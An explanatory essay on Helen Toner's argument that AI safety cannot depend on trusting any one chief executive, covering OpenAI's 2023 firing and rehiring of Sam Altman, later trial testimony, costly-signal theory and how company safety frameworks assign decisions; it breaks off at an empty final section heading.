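# Helen Toner's argument that AI safety cannot depend on trusting chief executives

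## What Helen Toner said and who she is

Helen Toner is an Australian specialist in AI policy who runs the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. From 2021 to 2023 she sat on the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In November 2023 she and three other directors voted to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. She has since said that "we're screwed" if the plan for AI safety depends on trusting any one person.

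AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behavior nobody intended. At a conference in June 2024, Toner complained that when people hear "existential risk", the field's term for threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, they think only of Skynet, the hostile computer network in the Terminator films. Axios' *Helen Toner* (2024) reported that she wanted people to think "holistically" about "civilization-scale bad outcomes" over the coming decades. On that view, a safety plan has to work for a long time, across many decisions and under whoever is in charge when each is made.

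### What the remark claims

Toner's remark is a conditional. She said what follows if a plan rests on one person, not that anyone's plan does. Critics can therefore disagree with her in two ways. They might say that boards, laws, auditors and competitors already constrain every AI company's leader, so nobody is relying on one person's character. Or they might accept that people are relying on it but deny that this is disastrous, perhaps because a capable and well-meaning leader can act faster than any committee. Evidence about institutions is relevant to the first objection and evidence about people to the second, and an argument about the remark can easily shift from one objection to the other.

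Every plan for AI safety involves trusting people somewhere, including the engineers who run the tests and the officials who read the results. Toner's remark is more interesting if "depend" means that one person's failure would be enough to make the plan fail. Engineers call a part whose failure would stop the whole system a single point of failure. Fitting a better part makes a breakdown less likely but leaves the design unchanged, so the usual remedy is to add a second part that doesn't fail for the same reasons. If this reading is right, replacing a chief executive with a more trustworthy one would lower the risk without answering Toner's objection.

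"Any one person" also includes people other than chief executives, such as a founder who holds most of the votes, a head of safety whose approval is the only check on a release, or a president with sole authority over which models may run. A law that moved the final say from a company's chief executive to a single official would face the same objection. Chief executives are the pressing case because they currently make, or can override, most of these decisions.

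Toner's argument needs only the premise that outsiders cannot tell in advance which leaders will prove reliable, and have little recourse if they guess wrong. It does not accuse any particular leader of dishonesty. An honest leader can misjudge a technical risk or get an overly optimistic account from subordinates. Investors can pressure a leader into giving way, or replace the leader with someone less resolute. Toner's remark was not a verdict on Altman, though a headline writer could easily present it as one, given how she voted in 2023. Whether Altman misled his own board is a separate question with its own evidence.

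"We're screwed" is conversational and has no probability attached. It is too strong if taken literally, since a single decision-maker might get every important decision right. The more defensible reading is that the chance of a grave failure would be far higher than anyone should accept.

### Toner's career

According to her CSET staff profile, *Helen Toner*, Toner took a degree in chemical engineering and a diploma in languages at the University of Melbourne, and later a master's in security studies at Georgetown. She advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI as a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, an early funder of AI safety research. She then lived in Beijing and studied the Chinese AI industry as a research affiliate of Oxford University's Center for the Governance of AI.

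She has been at CSET since its founding in 2019, first as director of strategy. The centre studies the security implications of new technologies, mostly for US policymakers. She became its interim head on September 2, 2025, succeeding Dewey Murdick, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director*. She still had the interim title when she testified to the Senate in April 2026, but her profile now lists her as Executive Director.

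Toner served part-time on OpenAI's board while working at CSET. She joined in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT made the research company widely known, and left two years later, after the attempt to remove Altman failed. Unlike most people who write about how to govern AI companies, she has held, at least on paper, the power to dismiss the head of one.

In June 2019, Toner testified on technology competition with China to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In May 2025 she gave a House Judiciary subcommittee recommendations for making American frontier AI more secure and transparent, and on April 22, 2026 she appeared before the Senate Judiciary Committee. She is invited partly because of her knowledge of China. AI companies often cite Chinese competition when they argue for less regulation, and few people who follow the companies closely can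 also judge those claims.

On the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2025, Toner discussed reported plans to supply the United Arab Emirates with hundreds of thousands of advanced Nvidia chips. She said companies would argue that China was ready to offer the same deal if the United States refused. The host, Rob Wiblin, objected that China could not make the chips. Toner agreed, and called the companies' argument "totally disconnected from the reality". She also objected to the computing power going to the Emirates, an autocracy that bans political parties and holds mass trials of dissidents. Neither objection depended on whether the people making the companies' argument were sincere.

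Silicon Valley's interest in her began on less friendly terms. Bilawal Sidhu, who hosts a podcast on AI for the conference organisation TED, recalled in a 2024 episode that news coverage and Twitter posts had given him the impression that she was a "techno pessimist" standing in the way of progress, or "a kind of maniacal power seeker". He changed his mind after meeting her. In Metacast's transcript, *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation*, he says the episode made him think about the difference between governance, the arrangements by which a company controls itself, and regulation, the rules that others impose on it. He came away thinking that technology companies need external rules. In June 2026 she also spoke at a summit that the business channel CNBC holds for chief executives.

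Some of this attention surely comes from the drama of 2023. Having served on a board does not make Toner right about boards, but when she talks about relying on a chief executive, she is speaking from experience.

### Chief executives and the boards above them

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each has a chief executive who runs the company from day to day, sets its priorities, and hires or dismisses senior staff. The chief executive answers to a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive, approves the largest decisions, and can dismiss the chief executive if it loses confidence in them.

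A board can have complete formal authority over a chief executive while knowing only the outline of that person's work. Directors usually have other jobs and meet a handful of times a year. Most of what they know about the company comes from the chief executive or people who report to the chief executive.

Boards also differ in whom they serve. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, who owe their duty to the company, which in practice means pursuing returns for its owners. A nonprofit has no owners. Its directors owe their duty to the mission in its founding documents, and they often choose their own successors. If they neglect the mission, the official who can sue them is normally the state attorney general. Investors in a business that a nonprofit controls may have no vote on who sits on the nonprofit's board, even if they are very unhappy with its decisions.

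A public benefit corporation lies between the two. It is a for-profit company with shareholders, but its charter names a public purpose. In Delaware, where many large American companies register, its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated purpose. The law does not set how much weight each gets, and courts will generally accept any informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgment could have made. Members of the public cannot sue over the balance, and shareholders can only if they together hold at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. The form therefore allows directors to put safety ahead of profit, and protects them from angry investors when they do, but it hardly requires them to.

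The two companies at the centre of the argument, OpenAI and Anthropic, use these forms. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in 2019 it created a for-profit arm controlled by the nonprofit's board, which is the board Toner joined. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, and the nonprofit still controls it. Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since its founding in 2021.

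### The decisions that need trust

What, concretely, would one be trusting these leaders to do? Much of it comes down to a few decisions about each new model.

Senior leaders at an AI company decide whether to train a model. A large training run occupies a data centre for weeks or months at enormous cost, so they decide its size and timing in advance. They also decide how well to protect the finished model from theft and how much computing power to leave for safety research.

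Staff at AI companies test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon or to break into computer networks. Many frontier companies publish a safety framework, a policy that lists the capabilities they test for and the safeguards that each one triggers. But the company writes the framework, chooses the tests and interprets the scores. If the testers want three more weeks and the launch is on Thursday, the chief executive can always be the one who decides whether to delay it.

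Deployment, meaning putting the model to use, is the decision outsiders notice most. In 2019 OpenAI announced a text-writing model called GPT-2 and held back the full version for nine months because it was concerned about misuse. No law required the delay. Toner wrote at the time about how the delay drew attention to what AI researchers should publish. The case is some evidence against a cynical view of AI companies, since OpenAI's leaders did restrain themselves. It also shows how much discretion they had, because they could have released the full version on the first day.

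A company can also use a model internally without releasing it. In July 2026, Toner wrote an opinion article for Fortune about an AI-driven cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. According to CSET's *Helen Toner* (2026), she argued that oversight must extend beyond pre-release testing to the advanced systems that companies use internally. Those systems matter more as they do more of the companies' research. A CSET workshop report from January 2026 described leading companies using each generation of AI to help build the next. Outsiders can examine a model to some extent once it is public, but they may not know that an internal one exists.

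Leaders also decide what to disclose. They can publish a worrying test result, share it privately with a government, or keep it to themselves. They have the same choice about accidents, and they decide what to tell their own directors. All the other safeguards depend on these decisions, because boards and regulators cannot respond to problems they have not heard about.

Last, a company can stop by abandoning a training run, delaying a launch or withdrawing a model already in use. Each of these costs money and may hand the lead to a rival. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reported in September that Altman says safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves. He may well mean it, but outsiders cannot easily tell, because a leader who did not mean it could say the same thing and would act the same way until stopping became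 expensive.

People who oversee OpenAI from the inside see the difficulty too. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2026) explained in September why he was joining the nonprofit board and its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees how the company manages risk. He thought there was a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI "in the very near term", and he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believed OpenAI could lower it considerably if it rose to the occasion. He wrote that outsiders should judge OpenAI and every other developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and he did not ask them to take comfort from his presence on the board.

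## How OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and then lost

In May 2026, while defending himself against a lawsuit by his co-founder Elon Musk, Altman testified that OpenAI's founders thought nobody should have sole control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), "no matter how good their intents are" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). The nonprofit board was their safeguard. It dismissed Altman in November 2023, but within five days it had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving.

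### The board's powers and what it lacked

OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit when it published its Charter, a short statement of principles, in April 2018. The Charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and declared that OpenAI's primary duty was to humanity. It also promised that if a safety-conscious project with similar values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. An ordinary company could hardly promise this, since keeping the promise might mean giving up its business.

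The research turned out to cost far more than donors would give. Altman testified that the founders realised this in 2017, when OpenAI's software beat the best human players at the video game Dota 2 and they saw how much computing power further progress would take (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Musk then stopped his quarterly donations of $5 million. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, raised about $50 million from charitable donors, but they needed hundreds of millions, and eventually billions.

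In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit. Investors' returns were capped, at a hundred times their investment for the earliest ones, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Investors had no vote on the nonprofit's directors, most of whom could not hold a stake in the company. OpenAI advised investors in writing to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

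A simple majority of the directors could remove the chief executive without the consent of investors or anyone else. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, told the jury that it is appropriate for a nonprofit's directors to dismiss a chief executive if they find that he is not advancing the mission. The Mendocino Voice also reported the testimony of Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined OpenAI's board in 2018. She testified that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about a structure meant to resist investors, but that it worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed.

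That was a serious weakness because the outside directors had no investigators or technical staff of their own. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and also a director, later recalled seeing McCauley at the company's offices about as often as the board met.

The staff had little reason to side with these directors against Altman. They worked with him every week and barely knew the board. Many also held a share in the for-profit company's future earnings, so their wealth depended on its growth. To keep most directors independent, a rule barred them from owning any part of the business, but this also gave them different interests from nearly everyone who worked there.

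Altman had also secured OpenAI's funding. According to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO,如何重返董事会?* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志 that retells the story from the journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, Altman began courting Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in 2018. Several Microsoft executives were willing to invest, but the company's co-founder Bill Gates was not impressed by OpenAI's game-playing software or its robot hand that could solve a Rubik's cube. He wanted a research assistant that could read books and answer questions about them, so OpenAI's researchers set out to train a larger language model that might persuade him.

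Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. According to Hao, some people working under Dario Amodei, a research leader who later co-founded Anthropic, then came to think that Microsoft had got more access to the technology than Altman had told them. Microsoft's investment eventually reached $13 billion, and OpenAI trained its models on Microsoft's computers. If Microsoft took Altman's side, the directors had no other source of money or computing power.

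### The directors' reasons and the answers to them

Toner first explained the dismissal publicly, and briefly, in December 2023. She told the Wall Street Journal that it was about a lack of trust, not AI safety, and wrote on X that the directors had no wish to slow OpenAI down, according to Fortune. In 2025 she rejected a popular theory that a research breakthrough called Q* had frightened the directors and that employees had warned them about it in a letter. She told the Cognitive Revolution podcast that the story was "totally false" and that the directors knew about the research but never received such a letter.

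In May 2024, Toner gave four examples, some much stronger than others, on Bilawal Sidhu's TED podcast. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports her general charge that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and in some cases lied outright. Altman replied the day after the podcast that he respected Toner but disagreed very significantly with her recollection. Bret Taylor, by then OpenAI's chair, said he was disappointed that she kept returning to the subject.

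The best-known complaint is that the directors learned about the release of ChatGPT, in November 2022, from Twitter. Altman did not deny it. He answered that OpenAI regarded ChatGPT as a low-key research preview, built on a model that outside developers had been able to use for about eight months, and that nobody foresaw its success. This answer is fair but incomplete. The omission would be clear misconduct only if the directors had asked to hear about launches of that size, and nobody has produced such a request. Toner's later testimony suggests that she saw the omission as typical. According to Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, she told the court that she "was used to the board not being ... informed about things".

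Her second example was the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. She said Altman legally owned the fund and had not told the board, although he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. OpenAI replied that it had temporarily put the fund in Altman's name because that was the quickest way to start, and that he had no personal investment or financial interest in it. He gave up ownership in 2024. Even if true, OpenAI's account does not explain why the directors, whose job included policing conflicts of interest, did not know who owned the fund.

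The third complaint is potentially the most serious, and for years it was the vaguest. Toner said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information several times about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had, so the directors could not tell how well those processes were working. She gave no details, and Altman offered no specific rebuttal. Taylor replied that an outside review had found the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety. That doesn't fully answer the complaint, because a board with no particular worry about a product can still object to being given false information about how the company checks it.

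For her last example, Toner said that Altman lied to other directors to push her off the board after she and her co-authors published a paper in October 2023 that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. According to press reports at the time, he allegedly told some directors that McCauley wanted Toner to go, when McCauley had said no such thing. Someone familiar with Altman's view told a reporter that Altman admitted he had been clumsy in trying to remove a director but denied trying to manipulate the board.

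Sutskever, who voted to dismiss Altman a few weeks later, also disliked the paper. He testified that it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish it, and that at one point he had supported Toner's removal. Altman's wish to remove her therefore proves little. The more important question is whether he misreported McCauley's opinion. The directors reportedly discovered that he had by comparing what he had told each of them, but they have not published those accounts.

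Toner conceded that Altman could always offer an innocuous explanation for any single incident, but her argument rested on their accumulation. After years of such incidents, she said, all four directors had concluded that they could not believe what he told them. This argument is hard to evaluate from outside, because a skilful deceiver and a busy executive who forgets to tell part-time directors things would both produce a series of incidents that can each be explained. The four directors had seen far more of the evidence than the public has, though much of it came from two unhappy executives.

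### From 17 to 22 November 2023

The board had six members that November. Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, voted to dismiss Altman. The other two were Altman and Brockman, who chaired the board. The majority against Altman was new; several directors had left earlier in the year. Sutskever testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year but thought it impossible while most of the board was obviously friendly with him.

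On Friday 17 November, Altman joined a video call from a hotel in Las Vegas, where he had gone for a Formula One race. Sutskever told him he was fired and that an announcement was about to go out. According to 中国企业家杂志's retelling of Hao's account, Altman asked how he could help. In the announcement, the directors said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered the board's ability to do its job. They gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. She had learned of the plan only the night before. Microsoft learned of the firing minutes before the public did. Brockman, whom the directors had removed as chair, resigned that day.

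The company's remaining executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission, a remark many people have since quoted against her. It is a defensible reading of the Charter, in which OpenAI had promised to put humanity's interests ahead of its own survival as a competitor, but it was a disastrous thing to say to frightened colleagues. Sutskever said in 2025 that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that these were not among them.

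Toner also told the Wall Street Journal that one of OpenAI's lawyers had pressed her to resign at once. The lawyer warned that she would breach her duties as a director if the company collapsed. Fortune reported that she regarded this as intimidation.

By Saturday the directors were losing control of how the firing was explained. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that the decision stemmed from a breakdown in communication, not from malfeasance or anything in the company's safety or financial practices. McCauley testified that she and her colleagues heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Ronan Farrow, who investigated the episode for the New Yorker, says in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI* that Altman also presented the reasons for his dismissal to investors as something vaporous.

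Meanwhile, according to Sutskever, the board held a call that weekend with Anthropic's leaders about merging the two companies and putting Anthropic in charge. Sutskever opposed the idea, and the talks ended almost immediately because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

On Sunday 19 November Altman came to the office to negotiate his return, but the two sides could not agree on who should sit on a new board. Late that night the directors appointed a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. Nadella then announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research group, and that colleagues could follow them.

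On Monday 20 November, OpenAI's staff published a letter to the board threatening to leave for Microsoft unless all the directors resigned and Altman and Brockman came back. They said Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. About 500 people had signed when the letter became public, and the count soon passed 700, out of about 770 employees. Murati's name came first. Sutskever signed too, and wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. He testified in 2026 that he had signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed, Ortutay and O'Brien reported.

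Many of the signatories also had money at stake. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale would probably have fallen through if employees had left en masse. Nobody knows how many signed for that reason. Some admired Altman, and others were angry that they had received no explanation. Toner believed that colleagues had told the staff they had only two options, Altman's immediate return or the end of the company, and that some feared what would happen if they opposed him and he came back.

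Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, signed for a different reason. According to a trial report on the site SarkariForms, she told the jury she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. The total number of signatures therefore included hers as well as those of people who thought the directors had been foolish.

The two sides reached an agreement late on Tuesday 21 November, California time. Altman would return as chief executive. D'Angelo would stay on a new board with Taylor, formerly co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever would leave. Altman got no board seat at first, and he accepted an outside investigation. But The Mendocino Voice reported from the trial that he had made the old board's departure a condition of his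 return and wanted a new one that was "stable" and "would work with me".

### What the later evidence adds

OpenAI's new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the firing. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024. They found that the old board had fired Altman because of a loss of trust between them, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They concluded that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They also found that the board had moved quickly, without conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Altman rejoined the board on the day the summary was published.

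Both camps have quoted the review, but it supports neither very well. The finding that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal means only that the directors were free to keep him. They may still have had good grounds for dismissing him, and the summary does not cover whether he told them the truth. OpenAI never released the full findings. Taylor and Summers heard them and expressed full confidence in Altman, which is some evidence in his favour, though they had been appointed as part of the deal that brought him back.

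Sutskever's memo is more informative. He wrote it in the autumn of 2023 at the request of the three outside directors. It began by charging that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying", weakened his own executives and set them against each other. Press accounts differ about its length. In a sworn pretrial deposition in October 2025, Sutskever agreed when a lawyer called it a 52-page memo, and 97.9 WEVE's trial report gives the same figure. He wrote a separate memo about Brockman, which may explain some of the confusion. He sent the Altman memo by disappearing email, and did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would "find a way to make them disappear" if he learned of the directors' discussions.

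The same deposition weakened the memo as evidence. Most or perhaps all of its screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever had also included her account of why Altman left Y Combinator, a firm that funds start-ups, where she said he had behaved similarly. Murati had heard this from Lightcap, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. (Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator, has said that its leaders asked Altman to choose between two jobs and he agreed.) Sutskever also didn't speak to several other people the memo named as witnesses. Asked why, he said that it hadn't occurred to him and that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

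One item in the memo partly supported the complaint about safety processes. Murati had told Sutskever that Altman misrepresented the view of Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI executive, on whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed to go before the Deployment Safety Board, an internal body that reviewed releases. Musk's lawyers argued at trial that Altman had released the model without a safety review and falsely told others that none was necessary. Schizer, assuming that the lawyers could prove this, said that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. Sutskever admitted in his deposition that he did not know whether the model had been reviewed.

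These witnesses are less independent of one another than they appear. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo relied partly on Sutskever, and Sutskever relied heavily on Murati. If Murati had been mistaken or unfair, much of the case would have been weaker.

But she did not withdraw it. In testimony that jurors heard in May 2026, she said her concern was that Altman said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She added that he had at times deceived her. Her lawyer had said in 2024 that she never approached the board to get Altman fired and had given it only feedback that he had already heard from her. This is compatible with her testimony, because a person can think a chief executive deceptive and still not want the board to remove him abruptly, with no plan for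 what happens next.

The widest body of evidence comes from the New Yorker investigation that Farrow and Andrew Marantz published in April 2026, after speaking to more than a hundred people. They obtained memos by Sutskever and Amodei and described the contents as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", as quoted in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026). Marantz told WNYC Studios that they found no smoking gun. They did find many smaller incidents, some of them trivial. For example, colleagues remembered Altman claiming to be a champion table-tennis player and turning out to be one of the worst in the office, though Altman said he was probably joking.

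In a more serious incident, before Amodei left OpenAI, Altman summoned him and his sister Daniela, who also worked there, and accused them of plotting against him. They called in the executive Altman had named as his source. The executive denied having said it, and Altman then denied having said it too. Amodei now runs OpenAI's main rival, which is a reason for some caution about his memos, but they cover earlier years than the directors' complaints, and he had left well before the 2023 dispute. The reporters also discounted much of what people told them. They spent months on lurid claims about Altman's private life, which rivals were spreading widely, and found no evidence for the worst of them. Altman acknowledged some trouble with telling people what they wanted to hear and said he had changed.

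Toner repeated her account under oath at the trial. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* quotes a fuller list of her reasons, which included complaints from two of Altman's managers and "his manipulation of board processes". Altman answered that he was honest and trustworthy. Under cross-examination, he refused to concede that the old board had fired him for lying and blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust.

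On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted their finding and dismissed the claims. Musk vowed to appeal, according to PBS. The jurors made no finding on whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose, Fortune reported, and they were not asked to decide whether Altman had been candid with his directors.

The evidence leaves little doubt that several senior people who worked closely with Altman did not believe what he told them. Some had no obvious reason to make this up, such as Sutskever, who still held a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified. There is much less evidence that any particular statement to the board was a deliberate lie. Outsiders have mostly one side's testimony and the other side's denial, and no one who has seen all the documents has published a ruling.

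### Why the power to dismiss did not work

In a podcast interview that came up at the trial, Altman said that the board had the legal ability to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called "its own kind of governance failure". California Insider also reported that he clarified in court that the outgoing board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed its own replacement. The directors kept their legal power but used it to reverse their first decision, because other people could make that decision too damaging to keep.

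The directors caused some of these difficulties themselves. They told almost nobody in advance, so Microsoft, the staff and most executives heard the news with no reason to accept it. They then gave no examples to support their decision, even when executives demanded them, and Shear reportedly threatened to resign unless they could document their case. Because they made no specific charge against Altman, he could say they had no examples. They also had not secured the support of Murati, whom they had chosen to run the company. Sutskever said in his deposition that the process was rushed and that the board was inexperienced in such matters.

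The directors kept their plan secret because they expected Altman to rally opposition as soon as he found out, and he did. But this justifies their silence before the vote much better than their silence afterwards. By Friday evening Altman already knew, and a few documented incidents might have persuaded some of the staff to wait. Confidentiality may have limited what the directors could publish, and naming their sources would have exposed Murati, but they could still have prepared a statement that their own executives could defend.

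Murati's and Sutskever's actions make it doubtful that a better explanation would have saved the decision. Murati had supplied the evidence and Sutskever had written it up, so they knew it as well as anyone, yet both signed the letter demanding Altman's return. By Monday the company was already collapsing, partly because nobody else had heard the evidence, so their signatures don't show how they would have acted after a well-prepared dismissal. But they do show that a person could believe the charges and still decide that OpenAI could not survive without Altman.

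This dependence was a flaw in OpenAI's structure, and more careful directors would have faced it too. OpenAI had denied its investors a vote but still needed their money and computers, and it had paid its staff in shares whose value depended on commercial success. Everyone whose cooperation the board needed after dismissing a chief executive therefore stood to lose from the dismissal. Directors of ordinary companies also risk losing staff, but they can usually appeal to shareholders who share their goals. OpenAI's directors served humanity in general, so they had no such group to support them in the negotiations.

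The board also had few options short of dismissal. Directors who doubted what Altman told them about safety reviews could ask him again, ask people who worked for him, or fire him. They had no inspector of their own to establish whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through its review. An inspector might have cleared Altman or given the board a finding to show Microsoft. The board was meant to catch Altman's failures, but it relied on the same information he did, so an error in that information could mislead both.

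The pressure that reinstated Altman would have worked just as well if he had been guilty of everything the memo alleged. Most of the people who applied it had not seen the board's evidence, and many had money riding on the result. This weakens the argument that nothing failed because four directors made a reckless decision on thin evidence and the people who knew the company best corrected it. The review's criticism of the directors' haste lends that argument some support, and a board that could ruin a company on a whim would itself be a danger.

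Microsoft's offer of jobs to everyone who left OpenAI weakened the directors' last resort, which was to hold out and let the company collapse. Toner's point that OpenAI's destruction could serve its mission assumed that its work would then stop or slow. With Microsoft's offer open, the same researchers would probably have continued that work under Altman, using Microsoft's computers and with no nonprofit board overseeing them.

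## From company promises to calls for law, 2023 to 2025

Sincere and insincere leaders can make the same promises, so outsiders need other evidence to judge them. In October 2023, a month before OpenAI's board voted to dismiss Altman, Toner published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper on what outsiders might look for. She wrote it with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels, also of CSET, and it is the paper that set Altman against her.

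### Promises that cost something

The idea of costly signals comes from the study of international relations, where governments that distrust one another have to tell real promises and threats from bluffs. CSET defines them as "statements or actions for which the sender will pay a price" if they back down. The price can be political, reputational or financial.

Outsiders can learn something from a company's signal only if a bluffer would find it too expensive to send. Suppose a reputation for caution would bring a company $100 million in contracts. A $10 million testing laboratory would then prove little, since a careless company could build one too and still gain $90 million. A promise to delay any model that fails a safety test would be more informative, as long as outsiders could see the results, because a careless company would expect more delays than a careful one.

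The paper describes four ways of making a signal costly. One is tying hands, in which a company makes a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a commitment to test and evaluate its models. The company loses nothing when it announces the commitment, but loses a good deal if it later breaks it. Another is sunk costs, which the sender pays at the start and cannot recover, such as investment in large testing facilities.

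Installment costs come due in the future. A company that accepts continuing verification of its AI systems, or tools that track how it uses the chips in its data centres, keeps paying as long as the arrangement lasts. A company pays reducible costs up front but can offset them over time. CSET's example is investment in interpretable models. These might cost more to develop, but the company could recover some of the expense if their faults were easier to find.

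The paper applied this to two releases. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a "system card", a document describing the model's risks and what the company had done about them. Researchers who wanted to understand those risks received it well, but the paper judged it less successful as a broader signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. Competitors had hurried to catch up, and Google had created a "green lane" to speed products through internal review. The paper said this looked much like the race to the bottom that OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid.

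Anthropic, by contrast, had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released a similarly capable product. The paper counted the revenue Anthropic might have lost as an installment cost, and concluded that the delay had made the company's safety commitments more credible.

This was probably too generous. Outsiders knew about the delay mainly because Anthropic told them, and they couldn't check how much money it had given up or whether the product had been ready to sell. The delay was also weak evidence of how the company would handle later models. When Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and advertised it as better than its rivals on many tests, some people who follow AI safety were dismayed, because they had understood from its leaders that the company would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. Others replied that the supposed promise rested on a few people's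 impressions of private conversations and a line in a blog post. Nobody could settle the argument, and an unwritten promise does little to constrain a company.

CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* concedes that signals can be noisy and that companies may think about costs differently from governments. It also says openness can conflict with privacy and security. For example, a company that published everything about a dangerous test might help someone repeat the dangerous part.

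### How a safety framework works

Meanwhile, companies were starting to write their promises down. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In a footnote to *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, Toner (2024) described all three as voluntary examples of "if-then commitments", which she called a helpful emerging framework for oversight. Under such a commitment, if a model can do a specified dangerous thing, the company must have specified protections in place before going further.

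Biological weapons are the usual example. The table follows one such commitment from start to finish, using OpenAI's December 2023 framework and Anthropic's policy as it stood from October 2024.

| Step | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | The company names a danger, such as a model that gives a novice substantial help in making a known biological weapon | The company |
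| Test | Testers compare people who have the model's help with people who have only the internet | The company, sometimes with outside testers it invites |
| Safeguard | The company adds filters that block dangerous answers and protects the model better against theft | The company, which also judges whether the protection is sufficient |
| Decision to proceed | The company releases, restricts or delays the model | At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he designates, though the board can reverse the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who inform the board |
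| Rewriting the policy | The company changes a threshold, test or safeguard | At OpenAI, its leaders, with the board overseeing them. At Anthropic, the board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust |

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results but only makes recommendations. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer in 2025 was Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders. Outside testers are separate from management, as is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which now elects a majority of Anthropic's board. But the company chooses which testers to invite, and its board need only consult the trust about amendments. The directors have more power, but they would rely largely on reports that management wrote, as OpenAI's board did in 2023.

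These frameworks still make a difference. Staff who want to delay a launch can point to a written rule, and journalists can compare the rule with what the company did. But the company can also change the rule, so a framework constrains the company only to the extent that changing it would be embarrassing. An amendment attracts much less attention than a breach.

Allowing amendments is reasonable, because in 2023 the companies were writing rules for models that nobody had built, and they were bound to get some of the tests wrong. But an outsider can't easily tell a correction from a retreat when the people making the change also want to launch the product.

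Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies' evaluation frameworks and alignment techniques (methods for making models behave as intended) also function as ways to influence the law. Opponents of a proposed safety law may point out that the industry already has safety policies. A framework can have this effect and still be a sincere attempt to prevent harm, so the motive is hard to establish and may not matter much.

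### Which promises survived

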